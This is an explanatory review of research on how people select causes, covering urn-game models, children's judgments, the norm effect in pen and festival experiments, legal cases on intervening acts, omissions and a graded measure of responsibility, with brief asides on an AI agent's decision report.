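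Other participants saw the same urns but a different round, in which the player drew a black ball from the high-probability urn and still won. These participants rated the rarest draw highest, at 7.65 against 6.36 for the middle urn. The odds and the rules hadn't changed, so people must have considered what actually happened. This is the best evidence for giving s a value above 0. People who stay close to the real round will often imagine the ball from the high-probability urn as black, and then the player needs both of the other draws to win. Across the two versions, the effect size model's scores correlated at 0.99 with average ratings, compared with 0.67 for the necessity-sufficiency model and 0.25 for the effect size model with s fixed at 0. Each correlation was calculated from only five averages.

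A third experiment, with 545 participants, slightly favoured the necessity-sufficiency model. To win, the player had to draw an orange ball from one urn, which was 95% likely, and a purple ball from at least one of two other urns, where the chances were 90% and 5%. When all three draws succeeded, participants gave the orange ball the most credit. When the likelier purple draw failed, they gave the most credit to the unlikely purple ball. Both models predicted these rankings, but the necessity-sufficiency model better predicted how ratings differed between the two situations. Its predictions also correlated more strongly with the average ratings (0.98, against 0.80 for the other model). The two models predicted individual ratings almost equally well.

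The new experiments favour the effect size model, mainly because it explains inflation where no single cause was necessary. They don't rule out a different version of the idea that people weigh necessity against sufficiency, and Quillien and Lucas suggest developing one. They also don't show how people do the calculation. *Assessing alternative models of counterfactual reasoning* (2026) introduces the Exogenous Sampler, a model that specifies the mental steps. In an experiment with probabilistic causes, some close to the outcome and some further back, it predicted people's judgments as well as the leading models did.

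### What children choose

If selecting a cause requires people to imagine alternatives and keep track of probabilities, young children might do it differently. Ozdemir and Walker tested 96 children aged five to seven and 179 adults in three experiments. In the first, toy stars sat on a music box. One star always spun when switched on, and another spun half the time. A big box played music only if both stars spun, and a small box played if at least one did. When both stars spun and the music played, participants were asked which star was the reason. In other versions, neither star spun and no music played.

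When the result needed both stars, adults chose the abnormal event 78% of the time, and when either star was enough, they chose the normal event 79% of the time. The children ignored the structure, and 31 of 32 chose the normal event. They might have preferred a star that always behaved the same way, so the second experiment used stars that spun 75% and 25% of the time. Again, 30 of 32 children chose the normal event.

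The third experiment replaced the stars with fans that pushed balls towards a goal, so that children could see how the causes worked. This time the causal structure affected their choices. Children chose the normal fan 94% of the time when one fan was enough, but when both were needed they chose the abnormal fan 43% of the time, indistinguishable from guessing. Ozdemir and Walker suggest that a visible mechanism helps children imagine what would have happened otherwise. That is plausible, but they didn't measure what the children imagined. With only 32 children in each experiment, the evidence for the change is also weak.

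Children pick out rule-breakers as causes. In a 2016 study by Samland and colleagues, which Ozdemir and Walker describe, a hedgehog and a bear each take five pens, leaving none. The bear is allowed to take pens, but the hedgehog is not. Five-year-olds, like adults, said that the hedgehog caused the problem. Unlike adults, they said so even when the hedgehog didn't know the rule. The children may have been matching a bad result with a bad act, without thinking about what the result depended on.

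Many children in the music-box and fan experiments first answered "both", and the experimenter had to ask them to choose one. "Both" was correct, and adults often find such answers better too.

### Pairs of causes, and explaining a loss

In almost all the experiments so far, participants rated causes one at a time. Konuk, Quillien and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Plural Causes*, also asked about pairs. They reused the game with urn probabilities of 0.05, 0.5 and 0.95, in which the player draws three balls and needs two coloured ones to win. Their 356 participants rated the middle urn highest and the other two about equally. When judging pairs, they clearly preferred the pair of the middle and high-probability urns, which usually produces a win. Adding or averaging the ratings of single urns would not predict this preference, because the middle urn would then pair about equally well with either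 of the others.

Both models can explain this if people treat a pair as a single event, which happens only if both of its members do. Konuk and colleagues give the example of someone who eats Gouda, chocolate cake and blueberry pie and gets a stomachache, as they would from any two of the three. The chance of eating cake is 0.8 and of eating pie 0.1, so the chance of eating both is 0.08. At s = 0, with the cheese held fixed, the necessity of the pair is the probability that the person has no stomachache, given that they didn't eat both cake and pie. The probability of not eating both is 0.92. The person avoids a stomachache only by eating neither, which has a probability of 0.18, so necessity is 0.18 / 0.92, or about 0.20. Sufficiency is 1, because cake and pie together always cause a stomachache. The score is 0.92 × 0.20 + 0.08 × 1, or about 0.26.

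A second experiment, with 311 participants, showed that people also group causes in ways the models don't capture. The player drew from four urns, two with purple balls and two with yellow, and won by getting two purple balls or two yellow ones. When all four draws succeeded, participants rated same-colour pairs 7.02 on average and mixed pairs 4.90, a stronger preference than either model predicted. The two rarest draws got the highest individual ratings, but they were different colours and were rated poorly as a pair. Participants may have thought of the rules as two separate routes to a win, or they may just have liked matching colours.

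The models did worst on losing rounds. A player loses by drawing at least one white ball from the purple urns and at least one from the yellow urns. When all four balls are white, one of the two from each colour of urn would have been enough for a loss, so both models predict deflation, with more credit for the white balls that were likely. People instead gave more credit to the unlikely ones. The models' scores correlated negatively with the average ratings, at −0.38 for the effect size model and −0.42 for the necessity-sufficiency model.

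Konuk and colleagues propose that people judge the causes of a loss as if losing required all four balls to be white. They compare this to ordinary language, where "The boys didn't do their homework" suggests that none of them did. They don't think participants misunderstood the rules. To represent this, they added a parameter w, the probability that an imagined round counts as a loss only if every relevant ball is white. With w at 0.77, the correlations rose to 0.82 and 0.87. But they chose that value to fit these same ratings and hadn't expected the pattern, so the proposal still needs an independent test.

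The fitted values of s also vary widely between experiments. For the effect size model, s was 0.73 in Quillien and Lucas's experiments, then 0.89 and 0.21 in the two experiments on pairs. If s measured a stable tendency to stay close to what happened, it shouldn't vary this much between similar urn games.

Negative outcomes are a problem even when the rule is simple. Konuk and colleagues point out that Gerstenberg and Icard had already found this in their billiard-ball experiments. When an outcome required two events and neither happened, simply reversing the rule didn't predict people's judgments about why it failed to occur. By contrast, the adults in Ozdemir and Walker's experiments showed no significant difference between explaining why the music played and why it didn't, but the first experiment had only 51 adults across four versions, so a moderate difference could easily have been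 missed.

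## Why people cite the person who broke a rule

In the necessity-sufficiency model, a broken rule affects causal judgment in the same way as a rare event. Many psychologists and philosophers reject that assumption. They accept the norm effect, in which people judge someone who broke a rule to be more of a cause than someone who did the same thing with permission. But they dispute whether the effect comes from how people think about causes, or from how people assign blame or interpret the question they are asked.

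### The pen experiment

The best-known demonstration is an experiment that Joshua Knobe and Ben Fraser published in 2008. Its story, reprinted in *Person as scientist, person as moralist* (Knobe, 2010), is set in a philosophy department where the receptionist keeps pens on her desk. Administrative assistants may take them, but professors are supposed to buy their own. Both groups take them, although the receptionist has repeatedly emailed reminders of the rule. One Monday morning, Professor Smith and an assistant meet at the desk and each take a pen. Later that day, the receptionist needs to write down an important message, but there are no pens left.

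Most participants said that the professor caused the problem and the assistant did not. Yet each took one pen, and taking pens was normal for both professors and assistants. The only obvious difference is that the professor broke a rule.

Knobe cites a 2009 variation by Roxborough and Cumby that counts against the explanation that the professor's act simply struck people as odder. Participants learned that the assistants never took pens and the professors always did, and the effect remained. In another study, Cushman and colleagues compared participants who disagreed morally about abortion. Opponents were more inclined than supporters to regard a woman's decision to seek an abortion as a cause of what happened afterwards.

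People can also cite a rule-breaker instead of the cause they would otherwise have named. *Causation, Foreseeability, and Norms* (Güver and Kneer, 2023) describes a case in which a man called Mark is rollerblading along a path when a cat startles a pedestrian, who steps in front of him, and they collide. Most people say the cat caused the accident, but if a rule forbids rollerblading on the path, most say Mark did.

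### Four explanations

There are four main explanations of the norm effect. They give different reasons for naming the professor, and only one of them treats it as a mistake:

| View | Why people name the professor | Is it a mistake? |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | They think about what would have happened if the professor had kept the rule | No |
| Pragmatic | They take the question to be about who is accountable | No, but their answer isn't about causation |
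| Responsibility | The ordinary word "cause" partly means "is responsible for" | No |
| Bias | They want to blame the professor, so they exaggerate the professor's causal role | Yes |

Hitchcock and Knobe defend the counterfactual view. If the professor had obeyed the rule, there would have been a pen for the receptionist. There would also have been one if the assistant had left a pen behind, but nothing in the story prompts people to think about that.

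The best evidence for this view comes from stories in which breaking a rule has a good effect. Reuter, Kirfel and colleagues (2014) point out in *The good, the bad, and the timely* that the professor's action both broke a rule and had a bad effect. One can separate the two by keeping the broken rule and changing the effect. Knobe imagines that the receptionist was planning to stab the head of department in the eye with a pen, so the shortage saves the eye. Hitchcock and Knobe ran experiments with this structure, and people still rated the rule-breaker as more of a cause. Nobody needs to justify blaming the rule-breaker for a good result, so a wish to blame explains this finding poorly.

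The pragmatic view comes from the psychologists Jana Samland and Michael Waldmann, who think "cause" is ambiguous. Someone who asks "Did the professor cause the problem?" may want to know what the shortage depended on, or who should answer for it. Knobe, who rejects the view, illustrates it with a building whose bathroom has been boarded up for three years. If you had to say on a questionnaire whether the building has a bathroom, you might well tick "no", because you'd assume the questioner wants to know about working bathrooms. Your answer wouldn't show that you had an unusual idea of what a bathroom is.

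If the ambiguity produces the norm effect, drawing attention to the causal mechanism should remove that effect. Samland and Waldmann tested this in *Highlighting the Causal Meaning of Causal Test Questions* by letting participants learn the causal facts from a series of trials instead of a story. The broken rule then had no influence on their judgments, which is good evidence that the effect depends on how researchers ask the question. However, the trials may also have changed the question by leading participants to work out what generally produces an outcome, whereas readers of the pen story select a cause of one event. A defender of the counterfactual view would expect rules to matter only when people select a cause.

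Justin Sytsma, Jonathan Livengood and David Rose hold the responsibility view, according to which "caused" has no second, purely descriptive meaning. When people say that Mark caused the accident, they mean something close to "Mark is responsible for the accident", and they are using the word correctly. If so, ratings of responsibility should follow the same pattern as ratings of causation, and in the pen story they do. Sytsma and colleagues also used the view to predict that an act would count as more of a cause if it was typical of the person who did it, since a habitual pen-taker seems more responsible for a shortage than someone who takes a pen once. Their 2012 experiments supported this prediction, a result that is hard to explain if people simply look for whatever was abnormal. But the match between responsibility and causation ratings doesn't favour the responsibility view over the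 pragmatic one, which predicts the same match whenever people hear the question as being about accountability.

The bias view goes back to the psychologist Mark Alicke. He thinks the ordinary concept of a cause is descriptive, but people apply it badly because of a "desire to praise or denigrate those whose actions we applaud or deride". In his view, people often react to bad behaviour at once, and then exaggerate the person's causal contribution to justify the reaction. The usual view is that people first work out what someone did and intended, and then decide how much to blame them.

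In Alicke's 1992 experiment, participants read about a driver who speeds home and collides with another car. Some read that he was hurrying to hide an anniversary present for his parents, and others that he was hurrying to hide a vial of cocaine from them. The driving was the same in both versions, but participants rated the driver with the cocaine as more of a cause of the accident. What he was hiding seems irrelevant to the crash, but Sytsma replied that participants might have thought it was relevant. When he repeated the experiment with a question about driving ability, participants assumed that the driver with the cocaine was a worse driver. That would be a legitimate reason to hold him more responsible, so Alicke's experiment doesn't establish that participants were biased.

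### People and the tools they use

In their most influential test, Samland and Waldmann (2016) asked about objects as well as people. Phillips and Kominsky (2017) describe the story and repeat the experiment in *Causation and norms of proper functioning*. In the story, Tom employs two gardeners, Alex and Benni, who each look after a third of his plants and share the remaining third. Tom reads that fertilizer is good for plants but that combining two kinds can damage them, so he wants both gardeners to use fertilizer A. Alex uses A, Benni uses B, and the plants they share dry up.

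People singled out Benni when asked about the gardeners, but the broken rule had no such effect when they were asked about the chemicals, even though Benni contributed to the damage only by applying chemical B. Their answers also depended on Benni's state of mind, which varied in other versions where he picked up the wrong fertilizer by accident, Tom forgot to tell him the rule, or Alex lied to him about it to get him into trouble. Samland and Waldmann argued that both results make sense if people are answering a question about accountability, because people don't hold chemicals accountable and often excuse ignorance.

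Phillips and Kominsky replied that people may imagine alternatives one piece at a time. The rule applied to Benni, so people imagine Benni doing something else, not the chemical behaving differently. To check this, the researchers first asked participants whether it was relevant to consider what each gardener, or each chemical, could have done differently. The answers of the 439 participants they analysed followed the same pattern as the causal judgments. Individual answers to the two questions correlated at 0.65 for the gardeners but only 0.28 for the chemicals. A sceptic could say that the new question has the same ambiguity as the old one, because participants who say it is relevant to consider what Benni could have done differently may mean that Benni was at fault.

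Their second experiment is harder to explain away because it involves an object that malfunctions. An academic department has a vending machine with three levers. Professor Smith always pulls the red lever, and an administrative assistant always pulls the black one. Later, a student who needs a pencil for a test can't get one. In one version, both levers correctly produce pencils, but professors aren't allowed to take them, and Professor Smith knows this. In another, professors are allowed to take pencils, but Professor Smith wants an eraser. The red lever is supposed to produce only an eraser, but it also produces a broken pencil.

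When the professor broke a rule, people tended to select the professor over the assistant, but they did not favour the red lever over the black one. When the lever malfunctioned, they favoured the red lever but not the professor. The researchers had described the malfunction as frequent, and participants' estimates showed that they didn't think it unlikely, so rarity can't explain the result. *Immoral Professors and Malfunctioning Tools* (Kominsky and Phillips, 2019) later set out the counterfactual explanation of such results.

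The pragmatic view didn't predict this, since a lever is no more accountable than a chemical. Its defenders would need a separate explanation for broken machines, and another for the billiard balls that people judged to be more of a cause when they weren't supposed to collide. The responsibility view fits the result better, because people readily say that a faulty lever was "responsible" for a shortage, and Sytsma and colleagues can treat that as the same normative idea applied to a thing with a function. The comparison isn't perfect, though, because the two versions differ in more than the norm. The professor wanted a pencil in one and got it by accident in the other, which may be why people excused the professor when the lever malfunctioned.

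Phillips and Kominsky also tried to produce the effect without any broken rule. In their third experiment, with 423 participants after exclusions, the professor was free to take pencils and all the levers that anyone pulled worked properly. Some participants described a way in which the professor might not have taken a pencil, others described a way in which the red lever might not have produced one, and the rest just described the story. All of them then rated two causes from 0 to 100:

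| What participants imagined | Professor as cause | Red lever as cause |
|---|---|---|
| No alternative | 18 | 9 |
| The professor acting differently | 33 | 10 |
| The lever working differently | 24 | 20 |

Each exercise raised the rating of the cause it concerned. Imagining an alternative can therefore make something seem more of a cause, even when nobody has done anything wrong. But the ratings stayed well below 50, so participants on average still disagreed that the professor had caused the problem. The exercise affected judgments less than the rule did in the original pen story, where most people were willing to call the professor the cause.

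Young children are a useful test because they may understand rules before they give much weight to what someone knew. In *The role of prescriptive norms and knowledge*, Samland, Josephs and colleagues (2016) studied five-year-olds and adults to find out whether the norm effect depends on judgments about mental states and blame. In the hedgehog story, the children, unlike the adults, ignored whether the rule-breaker knew the rule. This fits the counterfactual view, on which a broken rule is abnormal regardless of who knew about it. Defenders of that view say ignorance matters to adults because they see less point in imagining an ignorant person acting differently. Defenders of the other three views can say that the children do assign blame but haven't yet learned that ignorance is an excuse. Because the study can't distinguish between these explanations, it mostly shows that the norm effect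 appears early in childhood.

### Rules that have nothing to do with the harm

The responsibility view and the bias view are difficult to separate because, in both, a moral judgment drives the causal one. To find a case where the two views differ, Güver and Kneer turned to rules with no bearing on the harm. Sytsma has insisted that his responsibility view requires "that the norm-violating action is connected to the outcome", whereas the bias view does not require this, since any misbehaviour might make people want to blame someone.

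In 2023, Güver and Kneer reported three preregistered experiments with 1,162 participants. "Preregistered" means that they recorded their plans before collecting the data. *Causation, Norms, and Cognitive Bias* (Güver and Kneer, 2025) extended the series to five experiments with 2,688 participants. In the first story, which is based on a real accident, Mark is smoking at a music festival when Lauren, who runs the stage effects, launches coloured powder over the crowd. Neither she nor the crowd knows that the powder can burn. Mark's cigarette ignites it, and the fire injures several people.

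One version of the festival story mentions no rule. In another, the festival forbids smoking. In a third, it forbids people to go topless, and Mark is wearing only his underwear. In the last, the organisers have asked everyone to wear a green cap to break a world record, and Mark agrees but then changes his mind. In a second story, Mark has left trash bags outside his building, and they catch fire when sparks from some workers' saw land on them. Depending on the version, he has broken a rule against leaving things near the entrance, a rule that bags must be blue, or a rule that residents must tie their bags with a special sailor's knot.

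Some participants read only one version of a story. Others read two versions on the same page, one without a rule and one with a rule, and rated both men. The table gives the increase in the rule-breaker's causal rating in standard deviations. Psychologists usually call an effect of 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

| Rule broken | Festival, read alone | Festival, side by side | Trash bags, read alone | Trash bags, side by side |
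|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant (smoking, blocking the entrance) | 1.01 | 0.70 | 1.85 | 0.79 |
| Irrelevant (clothing, colour of bags) | 0.63 | 0.09 | 1.08 | 0.40 |
| Silly (green cap, sailor's knot) | 0.45 | 0.04 | 0.89 | 0.13 |

People who read one version rated Mark as more of a cause of the fire if he wasn't wearing a green cap. When they could see that the cap was the only difference, the effect disappeared, and over 80% rated the two men identically. Most participants evidently don't believe, on reflection, that such rules should matter. The bag-colour rule still had an effect when participants could compare the two men, but only about a quarter rated them differently.

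Defenders of the responsibility view might reply that people see a rule-breaker as careless, and that a careless person should have seen the accident coming. Güver and Kneer tested this by asking some participants how foreseeable injuries were before telling them about the fire. The rules about bag colour and knots made no difference to their answers, but the same participants later rated the rule-breaker as more of a cause, by 0.71 and 0.77 standard deviations. Participants who already knew about the fire said the rule-breaker could have foreseen it more easily, which looks like hindsight bias. A story about an accident at a shooting range gave similar results.

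The findings are also a problem for the counterfactual view. If Mark had worn the cap, the powder would still have caught fire, so imagining that he had kept the rule should not make him seem more of a cause. Güver and Kneer call this evidence preliminary because they didn't ask whether participants thought that keeping the rule would have helped. Participants could reasonably have thought so in at least one case, the shooting range, where the supposedly irrelevant rule forbids anyone to use the range without protective gloves and glasses. Mark had neither, so he wasn't supposed to be shooting at all, and if he had stayed away he could not have shot anyone. The green cap case is more convincing because its rule has no such connection to the harm.

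Güver and Kneer think the bias view best explains their results. They analyzed ratings from the first and third experiments, including only participants who had read a single version of a story. Once they took ratings of blame into account, the effect of each kind of rule on causal ratings was no longer significant. This result fits the view that people blame first and then adjust the causal story, but it also fits the view that they judge the cause first and then assign blame accordingly. Ratings from the same questionnaire can't show which judgment came first.

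The bias view has more trouble explaining the effect of the rules that did matter. Even when comparing the two men side by side, about two thirds of participants given the festival story rated the man who smoked against the rules differently from the man who broke no rule. Güver and Kneer suggest that some biases persist. For example, people still prefer a medical programme described in terms of lives saved to the same programme described in terms of lives lost, even after someone points out the inconsistency. That is possible, but if a bias can either vanish on reflection or survive it, neither result in the table counts against the bias view, which makes the view hard to refute.

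The side-by-side results are also hard to explain on the pragmatic view, even though that view is consistent with people holding Mark accountable for silly reasons. Participants answered the same question about both men, with one rating scale directly below the other, so it is hard to see why they would have interpreted "caused" differently for each.

### What is left of each view

None of the four views explains everything. The bias view has trouble with the happy endings and also with abnormal deflation, since a wish to blame should raise the rule-breaker's rating even when either act would have been enough. Deflation is equally unexpected if people are judging accountability or responsibility, since doing something forbidden hardly makes a person less responsible than doing it with permission. Only the counterfactual view predicted deflation, but it did not predict the green cap result.

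The norm effect most plausibly has more than one source. When a rule bears on the outcome, people consider what would have happened if the person had obeyed it, and this part of the effect persists when they reflect. Misconduct of any kind also seems to make people readier to call someone a cause, but this part mostly disappears when they compare cases. A modified responsibility view could also explain the first part. Güver and Kneer note that its defenders could say that breaking a relevant rule in itself makes someone more responsible, whatever the person knew or could have foreseen. Those defenders would still have to explain deflation.

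### Competence or bias

Knobe frames the dispute as a question about competence, the underlying capacity that people use to judge causes. Other things can interfere with a capacity without being part of it. If John sleeps with Bill's girlfriend, Bill may decide that John's poetry was never any good, but this doesn't mean that Bill's standards for poetry include a rule about girlfriends. Proponents of the bias view think the professor's misconduct distorts causal judgment in much the same way, while proponents of the counterfactual view think attention to rules is part of how the capacity works.

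In 2010, Knobe argued for competence because nobody had managed to remove the influence of morality. Part of his evidence came from a story about a company chairman who starts a profitable programme knowing, but not caring, that it will affect the environment. People say that he harmed the environment intentionally if the programme damages it, but that he helped it unintentionally if the programme benefits it. Patients with brain damage that blunts emotional reactions gave the usual answer about the harm, which suggests that people don't need to feel angry to give it. So did people with Asperger's syndrome, who tend to take questions literally, which suggests that the answer doesn't depend on guessing what the questioner wants to know. However, those studies asked about intention. Researchers have since found two ways to remove the effect on causal judgments, by teaching people the causal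 facts through trials and, for irrelevant rules, by showing them the cases side by side.

The answer matters to anyone who has to explain an event, because an explainer should reproduce the norm effect only if it is part of competent judgment. If it is, someone who reports that "the professor and the assistant took the last pens" has left out what the receptionist most needs to know, which is whose act broke the rule. If the effect is a bias, naming only the professor passes on an error, and the explainer should describe both acts as causes and mention the rule separately. On the pragmatic view, what the explainer should say depends on what the listener is asking. Güver and Kneer are most concerned about courts. Juries in Britain and the United States often decide what caused a harm, and they might think a defendant who broke some unrelated rule contributed more than they did.

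The same danger exists in a decision report. Suppose the supplier who sent the malformed file had also missed a paperwork renewal deadline that had nothing to do with the lost customer records. If the agent mentions the missed deadline, the overseer may well see the supplier as more of a cause, just as participants did with the man who wouldn't wear a cap. The skipped file check is different, because running the check would have saved the table. One way to tell such cases apart, based on Güver and Kneer's side-by-side method, is to imagine the same event without the rule and ask whether the person's part in it would look any smaller.

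## When explanations stop at a responsible agent

People name a person as a cause for acting deliberately as well as for breaking a rule. Hart and Honoré's criterion of choice, which favours deliberate acts, also affects how far back an explanation goes. In *Causal Judgment in Attributive and Explanatory Contexts*, Dray (1986) describes a man who knows a hurricane is coming and deliberately weakens the bracing of his neighbour's roof, which then collapses. An explanation could stop at the weak bracing and the wind, which just before the collapse were together enough to cause it, but it is natural to go back to the man who weakened the bracing. Dray says we trace causes back to a deliberate act but are reluctant to go further, to whatever made the man do it.

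### How a later act displaces an earlier one

This reluctance can relieve an earlier contributor of responsibility. In a case that Hart and Honoré discuss, the defendant had negligently left a lift shaft open and unguarded. A lad who knew the lift wasn't there posed as its operator and invited the plaintiff to step in. The plaintiff was injured, but the defendant was not liable. His negligence passes the but-for test, because the plaintiff would not have fallen if the shaft had been closed. Hart and Honoré argue that a free, deliberate and informed act breaks the causal connection when the person means to exploit a situation that someone else created. They make the same point with a forest fire. If a smoker drops a cigarette and a light breeze fans the flames, people trace the fire to the smoker, but if a stranger pours petrol on the dying flames, they trace it to the stranger.

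Not every later act has this effect. If someone leaves a car unlocked overnight in New York and it is stolen, leaving it unlocked is still a cause of the loss, because thieves commonly exploit unlocked cars. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* lists further conditions from English and American cases. The person who acts later must usually have intended the harm or been reckless about it, and must not have been acting under threat, very young, insane or very drunk.

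The legal scholar Glanville Williams adopted Hart and Honoré's approach and defended it by saying that the law treats a person's will as the starting point of their behaviour. *Novus Actus and Beyond* (2021) points out that Williams accepted that human behaviour has causes researchers can study. He claimed only that courts should disregard those causes when deciding who is responsible. The House of Lords took the same approach in *Kennedy (No 2)*, where a man died after injecting himself with heroin that the defendant had supplied. The judges held that the defendant had not caused the injection, because the man made a voluntary and informed decision. *Novus Actus and Beyond* objects that an addict craving his next dose is a strange example of someone choosing freely.

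The more recent case of *Wallace* shows how unsettled the principle is. A woman threw acid over her former partner, who was left in constant pain and later obtained legal euthanasia in Belgium. Her lawyers argued that the victim's choice and the doctors' act had broken the chain of causation, and the trial judge ruled that she had no murder charge to answer. The Court of Appeal disagreed and told the judge to ask the jury whether the victim's suicide had been reasonably foreseeable. The jury did not find that she had caused the death, but convicted her of causing grievous bodily harm with intent.

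Judging whether an act was free also involves values. Dray observes that we excuse someone who gave in to a gun but not to the threat of a frown, and that the difference is partly moral. He finds the same reasoning in the historian N. A. Graebner's account of the Mexican War of 1846. Graebner placed the cause entirely on the American side because the United States could have increased the pressure, moderated its demands or let matters drift, whereas Mexico could only fight or capitulate. That argument works only if one agrees that capitulating was unthinkable.

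Lipton objects differently: we would certainly blame the lad at the lift and might not hold the defendant responsible, but we might still say that leaving the shaft open was a cause of the injury. On this reading, causation in the lift case goes further back than responsibility.

### Voluntary acts and natural events

In *Judgments of voluntary and physical causes in causal chains*, McClure, Hilton and Sutton (2007) tested Hart and Honoré's intuitions about chains of causes. In four experiments, they asked people about chains with bad outcomes, such as a forest fire. One chain was based on the cigarette and petrol story. According to Summers, participants judged a person who fanned the flames to be a more important cause than wind that did the same, and a person who started the fire to be a more important cause than lightning.

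*Selecting explanations from causal chains* (Hilton, McClure and Sutton, 2010) examined how far back people go when each event leads to the next. If every event in the chain was physical, people tended to prefer a recent cause. If the chain began with a human action, they traced the outcome back through the recent cause to that action. This matches Dray's description of the roof and shows that people don't simply choose the latest or earliest event.

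People may prefer to cite deliberate acts because they think society has more control over them. In the 2007 experiments, how far people thought society could control each kind of cause predicted which causes they preferred. Laws and punishments, for example, can discourage people from starting fires but have no effect on lightning. Another possible reason is that deliberate acts might make more difference to the probability of the outcome, but measures of probability change generally failed to predict people's preferences. McClure and colleagues concluded that explanations may serve partly to direct attention to causes that society can do something about.

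The 2010 study found a partly statistical explanation. People's preferences followed their judgments of sufficiency, meaning how reliably the cause would bring about the outcome, more closely than their judgments of covariation, which ΔP measures. Judged sufficiency explained only part of the preference for human acts over physical ones. This makes sense if people assume that someone who wants a result will keep trying. An arsonist whose match goes out can strike another, but lightning has no goal that would make it strike again after hitting wet ground. Summers reports evidence that people do judge intentional acts to be more robust causes, meaning that they would still have led to the outcome had other conditions been somewhat different.

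### Two people acting in turn

When both candidates are people doing the same thing, the order in which they act matters. In an experiment by Reuter, Kirfel and colleagues (*The good, the bad, and the timely*), Alice and Zoe work for the same company and sometimes log in to its central computer. Nobody knows that if both are logged in at once, the computer sends an empty email to an address that doesn't exist. Each of 1,283 participants read one version of the story and said whether Alice, Zoe, both or neither caused the email.

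When the two logged in at the same moment, 81.5% answered "both". When one logged in half an hour after the other, 43.9% named only the later person and 39.5% answered "both".

The psychologist Barbara Spellman's explanation is that people choose the event that most raised the probability of the outcome. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that an email is sent only if Alice and Zoe both log in, and that each logs in on half of all mornings, independently of the other. Before either arrives, the chance of an email is 0.25. Alice's login raises it to 0.5, and Zoe's then raises it to 1, so the later login adds twice as much. In a row of dominoes, by contrast, the first push makes the last domino's fall almost certain and the later falls add little, so people choose the push.

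Other versions of the story added a policy allowing only Alice to log in during the morning. When Zoe broke it by logging in at the same time as Alice, 80.4% named Zoe alone. When Zoe broke it first, 62.7% still named Zoe even though Alice logged in later, and only 14.7% named Alice.

Reuter and colleagues say the policy had nothing to do with the email, since it was meant to keep someone free to answer the phone. But if Zoe had obeyed it, the two would not have been logged in together, so the policy is closer to a relevant rule than to the green cap. Spellman's account may also explain the result. If the policy means that Alice logs in on 90% of mornings and Zoe on 10%, the chance of an email starts at 0.09. Zoe's early login raises it to 0.9, and Alice's adds only the last 0.1. Reuter and colleagues acknowledge that participants may have assumed Zoe's login was unusual, or may have wanted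 to blame her.

Reuter and colleagues also found that a harmful outcome could make people less willing to name a culprit. In some versions, the double login deleted emails containing important customer information. If nobody had broken a rule and the two had logged in together, the share of people who said that neither of them caused the result rose from 11.1% to 43.2% when the emails were deleted. A wish to blame does not explain this increase. The researchers suggest that people hesitate to hold someone responsible for a bad result that the person could not have foreseen, though they didn't ask participants about responsibility.

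### What the agent knew

An agent's knowledge affects causal ratings, although under the but-for test it should make no difference. The email depended on Alice's and Zoe's logins in the same way whatever they knew. In *Acting knowingly* (Hilton, McClure and Moir, 2016), a natural event created an opportunity and something else then produced the outcome. When that something was a person's act, participants rated the person as more of a cause if the person had been aware of the opportunity.

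Kirfel and Lagnado (2019), in *I know what you did last summer (and how often)*, proposed that what agents know explains why people pick out unusual acts as causes. Someone who acts unusually is often better placed to foresee the result. Suppose that Alice logs in every morning and Zoe hardly ever does, and that both know the computer will crash if two people are logged in at once. Zoe can predict that Alice will be logged in and so foresee the crash, while Alice has no reason to expect Zoe.

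*Causal judgments about atypical actions are influenced by agents' epistemic states* (2021) reports four experiments on whether people see an unusual act as more of a cause because they assume the agent knew more about what would happen. Participants rated the person who acted unusually as more of a cause and also thought that this person knew more about the outcome. When the story removed that advantage in knowledge, the difference in causal ratings disappeared. This seriously challenges the idea that rarity alone makes a person's act seem like more of a cause. Inferred knowledge can't replace rarity altogether as an explanation, because people also favour improbable draws from urns, which have no knowledge. It also doesn't explain why participants named the later of two people who both had no idea that logging in would send an email.

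### People who did nothing

Explanations also stop at people who did not act. People cite Jack the gardener for the unwatered plants, but not the Queen or anyone else who could have watered them. Hart and Honoré counted such omissions as causes when they were "an abnormal failure of a normal condition", as when someone drives in the dark without lights. Jack may have forgotten the plants, so the special status of deliberate acts can't explain why people cite him. Summers concludes that abnormality explains why people cite omissions.

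The experiments he reviews support this. In a 2017 study of unwatered plants, Paul Henne and colleagues concluded that people identify an omission as a cause when, and only when, it violates a norm. Jonathan Livengood and Edouard Machery had earlier found that drawing attention to an absence was not enough to make people regard it as a cause. Pascale Willemsen's work suggests that norms even determine what counts as an omission, so people wouldn't normally say that the Queen omitted to water Jack's plants.

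Jack was "expected" to water the plants in two senses. People predicted that he would, and it was his job. If Jack were a bad gardener who seldom watered anything, nobody who knew him would have predicted that he would do it this week, but it would still be natural to say that the plants died because he didn't. The explanation therefore seems to depend more on a prescriptive norm, about what Jack ought to do, than on what people predicted. Dray says something similar about the Indian famine. The food authority judges the government partly by what it ought to do, and refuses to treat its past neglect as normal.

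An AI agent's failure to check a supplier's file is also an omission. Many other programs in the company did not check the file either, but nobody would list them as causes, because checking files was not their task.

Some legal philosophers reply that omissions are not causes. If a cause must be part of a physical process leading to the effect, the drought killed the plants and Jack merely let them die. This view keeps norms out of causation, as egalitarians also want to do, but its defenders must deny that plants die because nobody watered them.

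The law limits responsibility for omissions more strictly than ordinary speech does. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people are usually not liable for failing to prevent a harm, even if acting would have prevented it. The main exceptions are people who have a special status (such as parents), have undertaken to help, or created the danger.

### Degrees of responsibility

When many people contribute to a result, it may seem wrong to call each of them either a cause or not a cause. Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern proposed a graded measure in *Responsibility and Blame* (2004). An agent's degree of responsibility for an outcome is

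1 / (k + 1)

where k is the smallest number of other changes needed before the agent's act becomes decisive, meaning that it passes the but-for test. Someone who isn't a cause at all gets 0.

Suppose 11 people vote on a proposal that needs a majority. If it passes by 6 votes to 5, any one of the six could have defeated it by voting the other way. No other changes are needed, so k is 0 and each of the six has a degree of responsibility of 1. If it passes by 11 votes to 0, five others would have to switch before one voter's switch could defeat it, so k is 5 and each voter's degree is 1/6. If it passes by 8 votes to 3, two others would have to switch first, so k is 2 and each of the eight has a degree of 1/3.

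The total responsibility varies between cases, from 6 for the six voters in the close vote to 11/6 for the eleven in the unanimous vote. The measure also assigns responsibility to omissions that fail the but-for test. If a mechanic fails to repair a car's brakes and the driver never presses them, neither omission passes the test, but each has a degree of responsibility of 1/2.

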